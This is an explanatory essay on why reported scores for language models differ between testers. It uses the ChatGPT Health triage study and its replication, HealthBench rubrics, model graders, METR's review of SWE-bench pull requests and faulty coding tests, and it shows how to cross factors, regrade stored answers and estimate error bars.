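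The LLaMA gap is more likely to come from how the answer was read than from the prompt. Berkeley's and Stanford's scores for LLaMA 65B are 0.1 points apart even though their prompts differed. But EleutherAI's harness changed both the prompt and the way of reading the answer, so these runs can't confirm this. A fourth run, with EleutherAI's prompt and Berkeley's way of reading the answer, would have separated the two effects. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed their harness to match Berkeley's results.

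### How much wording matters now

Many researchers concluded from results like these that language models are very sensitive to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that rigid ways of reading answers caused much of the effect. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 paraphrased prompts. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When the harness compared the probabilities of the options, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model graded them, the standard deviation across prompts was half a point.

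This comparison also changed two things at once. The model grader replaced the rigid scoring, and Gemma-2 wrote answers instead of having its probabilities compared. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, help separate these changes because the models wrote their answers under both methods. There, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave scores about as stable as the model grader's. Reading answers carefully therefore seems to be enough for stable scores, whether a program or a model does it.

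An average score can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond. The model was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, whether it was right depended on the prompt, and gains on some questions made up for losses on others. Such changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they may not when a score is based on only four.

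Current reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks vary little with the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI lists four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, and no two have the same prompt and settings. One prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, and another specifies the form of the last line. The default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could produce that spread, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

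There are exceptions. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) estimates that replacing lowercase option letters with capitals raises accuracy by 6 points, and replacing them with numbers raises it by 5. Epoch AI also warns that changes to the prompt can have a large effect on agents.

Changing the answer format usually affects scores more than rewording the question. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which models' accuracy fell by 39.4% on average when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. People's accuracy fell by 22.3%, so part of the models' drop comes from written answers being harder for everyone. The options also contain clues, since the models still scored 6.7% above chance with the questions hidden. In tests of medical advice, however, changing the format can raise or lower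 scores.

### Where the 51.6% came from

The best-documented dispute over prompts and formats concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it two days later and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*) that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot had failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it.

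The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 prompts, and they entered each one in a new conversation.

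Every prompt told the product to rely only on the information in the message and to give a short explanation, a confidence level and one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The product had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians decided the right level for each vignette. For half of them, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and the 51.6% figure excludes those vignettes. Only four of the rest had D as the right answer. Two described the same asthma attack, one with test results and one without. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can occur when the body lacks insulin. Each of the four had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses, and the product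 chose C instead of D in 33 of them (51.6%).

The under-triage rate was 87.5% for asthma (28 of 32) and 15.6% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32). The overall rate of 51.6% (33 of 64) is the average of the two, so the same product could have scored very differently with another pair of diagnoses.

In response to a referee, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more emergencies with textbook symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The product recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither rate can be taken as the product's rate for real emergencies, because the six diagnoses weren't chosen to match the emergencies that users bring to it. OpenAI may also have been running a different version on 27 January, when the extra tests took place.

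Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports that the product did well on textbook emergencies but under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It does not mention that these cases covered two diagnoses.

### The authors' case and the referees' objections

*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports with the authors' replies. One referee objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type. Another said the prompts were unlike a real patient's, and suggested letting the product answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels. The same referee pointed out that there were only four emergency vignettes, and that 16 variants made the test look bigger than it was. If the variants hardly affected the output, the researchers had run far fewer than 960 independent tests.

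Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standardised text to measure the effects of race, gender and the other factors, since free-form messages would also have differed in style and length. That is a good reason to use standardised text in a study of bias, but it does less to support the 51.6% figure, which doesn't compare variants.

They also argued that requiring a letter as the answer makes the results reproducible, because nobody has to interpret the answer afterwards. This is true, but it leaves open whether the product would have given the same advice in its own words, which they acknowledged as a limitation. They confirmed that they had used one prompt template, with a longer and a shorter form for the two kinds of vignette, and had tested no alternative wordings.

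Their third argument was that real messages are less complete and less organised than vignettes, so the product would probably do no better in actual use. Their own emergency results don't support this. The product under-triaged 18 of 32 emergencies when the vignette included test results and 15 of 32 when it didn't. Chance could explain the difference, but the test results didn't help. A chatbot can also ask for missing information in a real conversation. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI likewise objected that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

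Ramaswamy and colleagues had good reasons to test emergencies. A referee thought that people in an emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The team replied that some people will consult it anyway, that a missed emergency can be fatal, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench covers emergency referrals. Their study shows that in January 2026 the product repeatedly told a patient with this asthma attack to see a doctor within two days, though whether that advice was wrong is disputed.

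### A replication in two-by-two form

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, measured how much the prompt and answer format affected such results. They first tested five models on 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. The models chose the right level in 63.6% of cases when given an exam-style prompt and required to answer with a letter, and in 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in free text.

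They then looked at one of their own asthma cases more closely. When they required a letter as the answer, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they could answer freely. Two Claude models did so in all 25 runs with either format. This was the main evidence for the paper's title.

But the comparison of 63.6% with 70.1% changed the general instructions to the model and the answer format at the same time, and it didn't use the original study's cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore ran a second study with Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each vignette in its original wording and as a message that a patient might write, with the same facts. The models answered each version either with a letter or in free text. Two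 language models then assigned a letter to each free-text answer.

This is a two-by-two design, with two wordings and two answer formats in all four combinations.

| Wording | Answer format | Right level, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
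| Patient's | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

With the original wording, switching from a letter to free text lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 points. With a forced letter, switching to the patient's wording raised it by 2.6 points. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give 83.2% (81.8 − 1.2 + 2.6). The measured figure is 78.7%, or 4.5 points lower. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on whether the other has been made.

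The effect of the answer format here depends on the wording. Free text lowers the score by 1.2 points with the original wording and by 5.7 points with the patient's wording. A tester who compared only the first and last rows would have found a drop of 3.1 points and couldn't have said which change caused it.

The emergencies show a similar pattern with larger numbers. Free text alone raises under-triage by 18.7 points, and the patient's wording alone raises it by 4.1. If the two effects simply added, the rate would be about 40%, but the measured rate is 50%. These percentages come from only four vignettes and have wide margins of error. An overall score can also hide a change that matters. With the original wording, free text hardly changed accuracy over all 60 vignettes but doubled under-triage on the emergencies.

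### How same-day advice counted as a miss

The individual vignettes show where the rise came from. The table shows how often the advice recommended less urgent care than the emergency room. The free-text column gives two numbers where the two graders disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, letter, 16 variants | Six models, original wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text |
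|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The models' free-text answers to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis message all gave much the same advice. They said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or could not be checked. For the symptoms-only asthma message, the answers advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

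None of the scale's four letters matches this advice. C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency room now, so "today" falls between them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the graders to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, and the graders often chose C. When the models had to choose a letter for the same ketoacidosis message, they chose D every time.

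Every free-text answer to the patient-worded emergencies that counted as under-triage got a C. No grader read any of them as advice to stay at home or wait for weeks, so the 50% is a poor measure of how often the models would have left a patient in danger. Only one physician on the team checked free-text answers to these messages, and just two of them. The physician agreed that both amounted to C but thought that C was appropriate and safe.

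The scoring may not be the only thing that changed. The models wrote separate answers for each format, and having to choose a single letter may have made them more cautious. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the advice as identical. A cleaner test would have each model write its advice first and then choose a letter for that advice in the same conversation. If the model still chose D when the graders chose C, the difference would come from how the model and the graders converted the same advice into a letter.

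Free-text answers are also less definite than a multiple-choice letter. About 60% of the 720 answers to patient-worded messages gave advice that depended on facts the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that ends after one message has to score these answers before the patient can reply.

The correct level for the asthma case is in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to low oxygen, a weak breath test and raised carbon dioxide as signs that the patient's breathing may soon fail. But those measurements appear only in the version with test results, and the symptoms-only version still requires D. The physician on Fraile Navarro's team doubted that D was right for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The dispute may excuse some of the misses in the last row of the table, but ChatGPT Health also chose C in 13 of the 16 variants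 that included the measurements.

### Why 51.6% and 17% can't settle the dispute

The replication's most quoted comparison is between the product's 51.6% and the six models' 17%. The two figures come from different systems and different variants, but both tests used the original wording and required a letter as the answer, so neither wording nor answer format can explain the gap.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so they tested their six models through APIs, without the product's instructions or safeguards. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind the product. A smaller model might well miss emergencies that larger ones recognise, so we can't conclude from the 17% that the test caused the product's failures.

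The replication also used only one of the 16 variants, the reference variant, in which the patient is a white man whose friends haven't played down his symptoms and who has no trouble getting care. On that variant, the product missed 1 of the 4 emergencies. On the 15 other variants, it missed the emergency in 32 of 60 responses, or 53%. The fair comparison is therefore 1 in 4 for the product against 1 in 6 for the other models, but a single different answer would change the product's rate by 25 percentage points.

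Leaving out the other variants could hide real failures. In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without a reassuring friend or relative, but in only one of the eight variants with such a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that reassurance had no such effect on the product's under-triage of clear cases. This suggests another interaction, in which the effect of a variant depends on the model.

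The second study also reversed part of the first. Free answers to patient-style messages scored 6.4 points higher than the exam format in the first study but 3.1 points lower in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage doesn't hold in general. They attribute the reversal to differences in the cases, to changing two things at once in the first study, and to turning free text into a letter.

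The effect of forcing GPT-5.2 to answer with a letter depended heavily on the case. Under that constraint, the model chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs on the asthma case the researchers had used in their first study, but in all 16 variants of Ramaswamy and colleagues' symptoms-only asthma case. The researchers have since narrowed their paper's title and conclusions. They originally claimed that format rather than capability caused the failures, and now claim only that measured accuracy depends on the format.

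The effect also depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-by-two design on three small models with public parameters. With patient wording, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 16.7 points but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's by 10. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's by 6.7 points, though that drop could be due to chance. A correction derived from one model could therefore make another model's score worse.

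In the same paper, the researchers looked for the effect inside the models by training simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was processing the case description, the classifiers worked about equally well for both formats (AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00). They worked less well on the activity just before the model chose its letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how the model turns its reading of the case into an answer, although the classifiers may have missed other differences.

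Results for newer systems don't resolve the dispute. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The study tested general chatbots on different questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% rate doesn't show that ChatGPT Health has improved since January.

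The 51.6% is best read as a measure of how one product answered 64 closely related prompts over three days. It is good evidence that the product handled one asthma case differently from how three physicians wanted, but weak evidence about emergencies in general. The replication shows that wording and format can move such a figure from 17% to 50% in other models, but it doesn't show what the product's figure would have been in another format.

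### How to rerun a test with one change at a time

To explain a gap between two scores, an evaluator should first repeat one of the original tests exactly. If the repeat gives a different score, the two runs differ in some way nobody has listed, and the effect of any later change will be hard to interpret. In the triage dispute, this step would have required the product itself, which the replication couldn't use.

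The next step is to change one element and hold everything else fixed, which is hard to do. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the vignettes in patients' language, a physician checked all 60 and found that 8, including one of the four emergencies, no longer conveyed the same urgency. The researchers replaced those 8, but another difference remained. The original prompt asks for an explanation along with the letter, while their patient-worded version with a forced letter forbids one. That difference may account for some of the 2.6-point gain from the patient's wording.

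A change can also break the code that reads the answers. In another experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a clinician-style instruction before each patient's message. Their first program for reading the answers couldn't handle the formatting that some models added, so it recorded over-triage that hadn't happened. Reading a few dozen raw answers after each change would catch most such errors.

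Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point isn't enough, because it can't reveal interactions like the one in the triage study. The tester has to cross the factors, which means running every combination of the options. The interaction is then the effect of one change in one setting minus its effect in the other:

Interaction = (patient's wording, free text − patient's wording, letter) − (original wording, free text − original wording, letter)

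For overall accuracy, the interaction is (78.7 − 84.4) − (80.6 − 81.8), or −4.5 points. The original wording with free text had only one run, while the other combinations had two. On the matching run, the original wording with a letter scored 81.4% instead of 81.8%, which makes the interaction −4.9 points.

Crossing soon becomes expensive because each added factor with two options doubles the number of runs, so two factors need four runs of the test and five need 32. A tester with little money can start with the two or three differences most likely to matter, judging by earlier studies of similar tests. For a multiple-choice exam, the tester would usually vary the answer format and the way of reading the answer before the wording of the question, and for an agent, the tester would start with the scaffold.

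Scores should be averaged over some test choices but reported separately for others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, paraphrases of a prompt and repeated runs as samples from a larger pool, so averaging over more of them makes the score more precise. Adding items or repeats won't remove the effect of the model, the temperature or the scoring method, so the paper recommends reporting how much the score changes with such choices alongside the score itself. It counts two prompts as paraphrases only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. By that rule, asking for free text instead of a letter is a different measurement, and averaging the two formats would hide the difference between them.

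A report of a crossed test should therefore give each model's score for every combination. In the triage study, four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher when they answered patients' messages with a letter instead of free text, while the two Gemini models changed by less than two points. The average gain of 5.7 points is too high for the Gemini models and too low for some of the others.

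Testing the four emergency vignettes on ChatGPT Health itself, in all 16 variants and all four combinations of wording and format, would do the most to resolve the dispute over the product. This would take only 256 conversations, and Ramaswamy and colleagues held 960 in three days. The original format would need to be rerun as well, because OpenAI may have updated the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a further condition in which the model can ask questions and the patient's replies follow a prewritten script. That would test OpenAI's objection directly, because the product could ask for a glucose reading before anyone scored its advice.

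## Comparing how the answers were graded

Two testers can collect identical answers and still publish very different scores if they grade by different rules. Suppose an answer has six parts, and a model gets each part right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A tester who gives partial credit reports a score of 75%. A tester who requires all six parts to be right reports 18% (0.75⁶), or a failure rate of 82%. Rao and colleagues' failure rates above 80% also come from an all-or-nothing rule.

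The parts are seldom independent, because a model that misreads a case tends to get several parts wrong at once. If every wrong answer were wrong in all its parts, both rules would give 75%. If the same errors were spread out so that every answer contained at least one, the all-or-nothing score would be zero. A reader therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other without the individual marks.

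### Answer keys and unreadable answers

Before a program can check a model's reply against an answer key, it has to find the chosen option in the reply. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined what happens when it can't. They applied the published grading code of eight benchmarks to stored answers from five small models that read both images and text, then changed only the rule for unreadable answers.

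The grading rule mattered most on MMAD, a benchmark about spotting defects in industrial products. When MMAD's code can't find an option letter in a reply, it picks the option with the closest spelling. A model that answers a yes-or-no question with "The object is a nail" is counted as answering "Yes". Under this rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When Hasan and Lwowski counted unreadable answers as wrong, the same replies scored 44.4% and 52.2%, about 21 and 22 points lower. The other three models always gave a clean letter, so their scores didn't change.

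Neither rule correctly identifies the answers in the unreadable replies. Human readers checked 110 of these replies and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong is too harsh, because 17% gave the right answer in words.

Changing the rule could have moved a score by at most the share of unreadable answers, which was 29% for Pixtral and 37% for Llama. But a program can also misread replies that look clear to a person. The code for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and picks an option at random when it finds no match. Accepting both forms and counting the remaining unreadable answers as wrong raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%. On MMAD, a reasoning model scored 78.4% when the program took the last option letter in the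 reply and 68.9% when it took the first, because the model repeated the options before answering. MMAD's published code includes both methods.

Hasan and Lwowski tested only models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Larger models usually follow format instructions better, but not always. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) asked models 137 questions about the English that young children learn to read. Its program could grade only 103 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, of which 95 were right. Another model then read the rest. The table shows the resulting scores in per cent, with the first row calculated from the published counts.

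| Treatment of unreadable answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 69.3 | 38.0 |
| Leave them out | 92.2 | 53.6 |
| Have another model read them | 94.2 | 48.9 |

Leaving unreadable answers out hardly affected Claude's score but flattered Qwen's, because most of Qwen's unreadable answers were wrong.

### Models as graders

When answers are free text, testers often ask a model to rate them on a numerical scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales, then converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 100, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Few testers would choose the last scale, so the 4-point gap between the first two is a better guide to how much the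 choice of scale affects published scores.

The odd scales show how the grader picks its numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because of a bias toward round numbers, although a 7.0 there converts to only 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, the round number 5 is also the maximum, and the model gave it in 78.9% of cases. Telling the grader to give the maximum for a fully correct or excellent answer made the scales agree much better on mathematics problems, but helped less on Arena-Hard.

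Model graders can also be more generous than people. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts and four current models rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On a five-point scale for overall quality, the models' averages were 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts'. Repeating the grading wouldn't reveal this, because a grader can be equally generous every time. The experts hadn't trained together on a common standard, so some of the gap may reflect different ideas of what a 3 or a 5 means.

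A model grader may also favour models from its own developer. Lelièvre and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence that models can favour their own outputs. For their own benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues used graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looked at answers that one grader accepted and the other two rejected. They found that graders were not meaningfully more lenient towards their own developer's models.

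This result may not apply to longer answers. The graders checked short factual answers and were allowed to ignore only differences in capitalisation, hyphens and spacing, which left little room for favouritism. The check also didn't cover the unreadable multiple-choice answers. Claude Sonnet 5 graded those alone, and marked all 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unreadable English answers as correct. They may well have been correct, but a grader from another company could have confirmed it.

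Kiuchi and colleagues' ratings are weak evidence against favouritism in longer answers. In six sessions, an older Claude model played the counsellor, and Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the counsellor's empathy did not differ significantly from the experts' ratings. Six sessions are too few to detect a small bias. As a sensible precaution, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the model and the first grader come from the same developer.

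### Rubrics and HealthBench

Testers can reduce a grader's discretion by giving it a rubric, as OpenAI does in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and some criteria apply to many conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a reply should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes how GPT-4.1 judges each criterion in a separate request. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

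Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about current medicines and 3 for plain language, and subtracts 5 for a wrong dose. A reply that advises emergency care and asks about medicines, but uses jargon and gives a wrong dose, scores 47% ((7 + 5 − 5) ÷ 15).

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing grading can arise again within a single criterion, depending on its wording. Some criteria award their points for meeting "all of the following" requirements, and others for meeting "at least one of the following". *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined such criteria in HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with clinicians. It split them into separate items that shared the original points, then regraded the same replies.

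Splitting an "all of" criterion raised the score by 18.9 points in conversations that had one, because replies could then earn partial credit. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them. The two effects partly cancelled out over the whole benchmark, where six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points and kept the same ranking. Dixit and Hosseini point out that these results don't make the original wording wrong, since a physician may have meant that one of several actions was enough.

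Changing the grader can have a larger effect. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On the part of HealthBench that uses only criteria shared across conversations, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two runs of the model. *MeditronFO* therefore compares only scores from the same grader. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, every model met fewer criteria under a stricter grader.

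Physicians can't easily settle which grader is right, because they disagree with each other too. For HealthBench, physicians judged thousands of replies against the shared criteria. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.70 against the physicians' judgments, and the physicians scored 0.67 against each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. Much of this disagreement averages out over many cases, unless one grader is consistently stricter.

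A rubric can also miss mistakes that its writers didn't foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error at a time into models' replies, such as a wrong dose, and graded both versions. The most common result was no change in the score. Under the HealthBench rubrics, the original reply won 60% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, where 50% would mean the scores didn't distinguish the two versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A high rubric score therefore shows that a reply contains what the physicians asked for, but not that the rest of it is correct.

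### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests to check whether new code works. The project maintainers who decide which changes to accept also care about readability, documentation and whether a change fits the rest of the project. METR compared these two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points) on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

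For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project, for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model matching the human changes would get 100%. The average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing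 for their inconsistency.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem. They judged each change on a single submission, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise it. An agent that could do the same would probably get more of its work accepted.

The first study found no changes ready to merge, while the second found that about half of the changes that passed the tests were acceptable. Differences in task size and grading standard help explain this. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines of changed code in the first study and about 17 in the second. All four passing changes in the first study lacked adequate tests of their own, which METR counted as a fault, but in the second study METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

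### Tests that reject correct work

Program tests can also be too strict. OpenAI gave this as one of its two main reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, along with contamination. It reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", although the task never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

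The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. The 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty are alone 16.4% of the 500, so Epoch AI's estimate looks too low unless the two used very different standards for a fault. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included that detail from the project's later release notes.

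METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that could reject a correct solution. A model may fail such a test with code that is wrong anyway. OpenAI also picked its problems from those most likely to have faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work can pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing some of the broken ones. Passing or failing a broken task is not reliable evidence of what a model can do.

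### How the attempts were counted

A tester who repeats each question can report pass@k (at least one success), pass^k (a success every time) or the result of a majority vote, which submits the model's most common answer. The table shows the expected scores in per cent for a model that is right 60% of the time on average. In the majority column, a question counts as right only if more than half of the attempts gave the correct answer.

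| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | At least one right | Majority right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 60% on every question | 3 | 93.6 | 64.8 | 21.6 |
| 60% on every question | 5 | 99.0 | 68.3 | 7.8 |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 5 | 91.6 | 57.7 | 29.6 |

A majority vote helps on questions that the model usually gets right, so it raises the score of a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. It can also lower a score, as the last row shows, because it hurts on questions that the model usually gets wrong. In practice, it may do a little better than the table suggests, because wrong answers often differ from each other, so the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. The method works best for answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers or option letters.

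### Detecting and measuring a grading difference

A reader can often find the grading rule in a paper's methods section or published code, and can also look for clues in the scores. If a model scores well below the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test, the grading program probably failed to read many of its answers. If the denominator is smaller than the number of questions, the tester probably left some answers out. When one report's scores are lower than another's for every model but the ranking is the same, a stricter grader is a likely cause. When only a few models score lower, the program may have failed to read their answers.

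Regrading stored answers can show how much of a gap comes from grading. Suppose one laboratory reports 80% for a model and another reports 68%. If the second laboratory's grader gives the first laboratory's answers 70%, grading accounts for 10 of the 12 points, and differences in the answers account for the other 2. Regrading the second laboratory's answers with the first laboratory's grader is also useful, because a grader may be stricter about one set of answers than the other. If the testers stored every attempt, anyone can also recalculate the score by counting a question as correct only when the most common answer is right, or only when every attempt is right.

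Regrading can't show how the model would have answered a different prompt, or whether an agent would have improved its code after a reviewer's comments. It also can't fix a scale with no option for an answer, such as the triage scale that had no letter for same-day care. If two graders disagree, regrading alone doesn't show which is right. To find out, people have to read a sample of the answers without knowing how either grader marked them. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes about one person-day per benchmark for multiple-choice answers. In their study, a model that followed the same instructions agreed with the human reader on 127 of 130 answers, so it could have read the rest.

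## Asking whether chance explains the gap

Two tests of the same system will usually give slightly different scores even when the cases, prompt and grading match. Each test uses a limited number of items, and the model may answer the same item differently on another run. A reader needs little more than the two scores and the number of items to estimate how large a gap chance could produce.

### The error bar on one score

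Benchmark reports seldom included error bars when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them for language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true value, which is the model's score on the whole pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly:

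Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or about 3 points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, from 71% to 83%.

Readers should check which range a report's error bars show. Epoch AI's main chart shows one standard error either way, which captures the true value only about 68% of the time. Bars showing a 95% range would be about twice as long.

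### The gap between two scores

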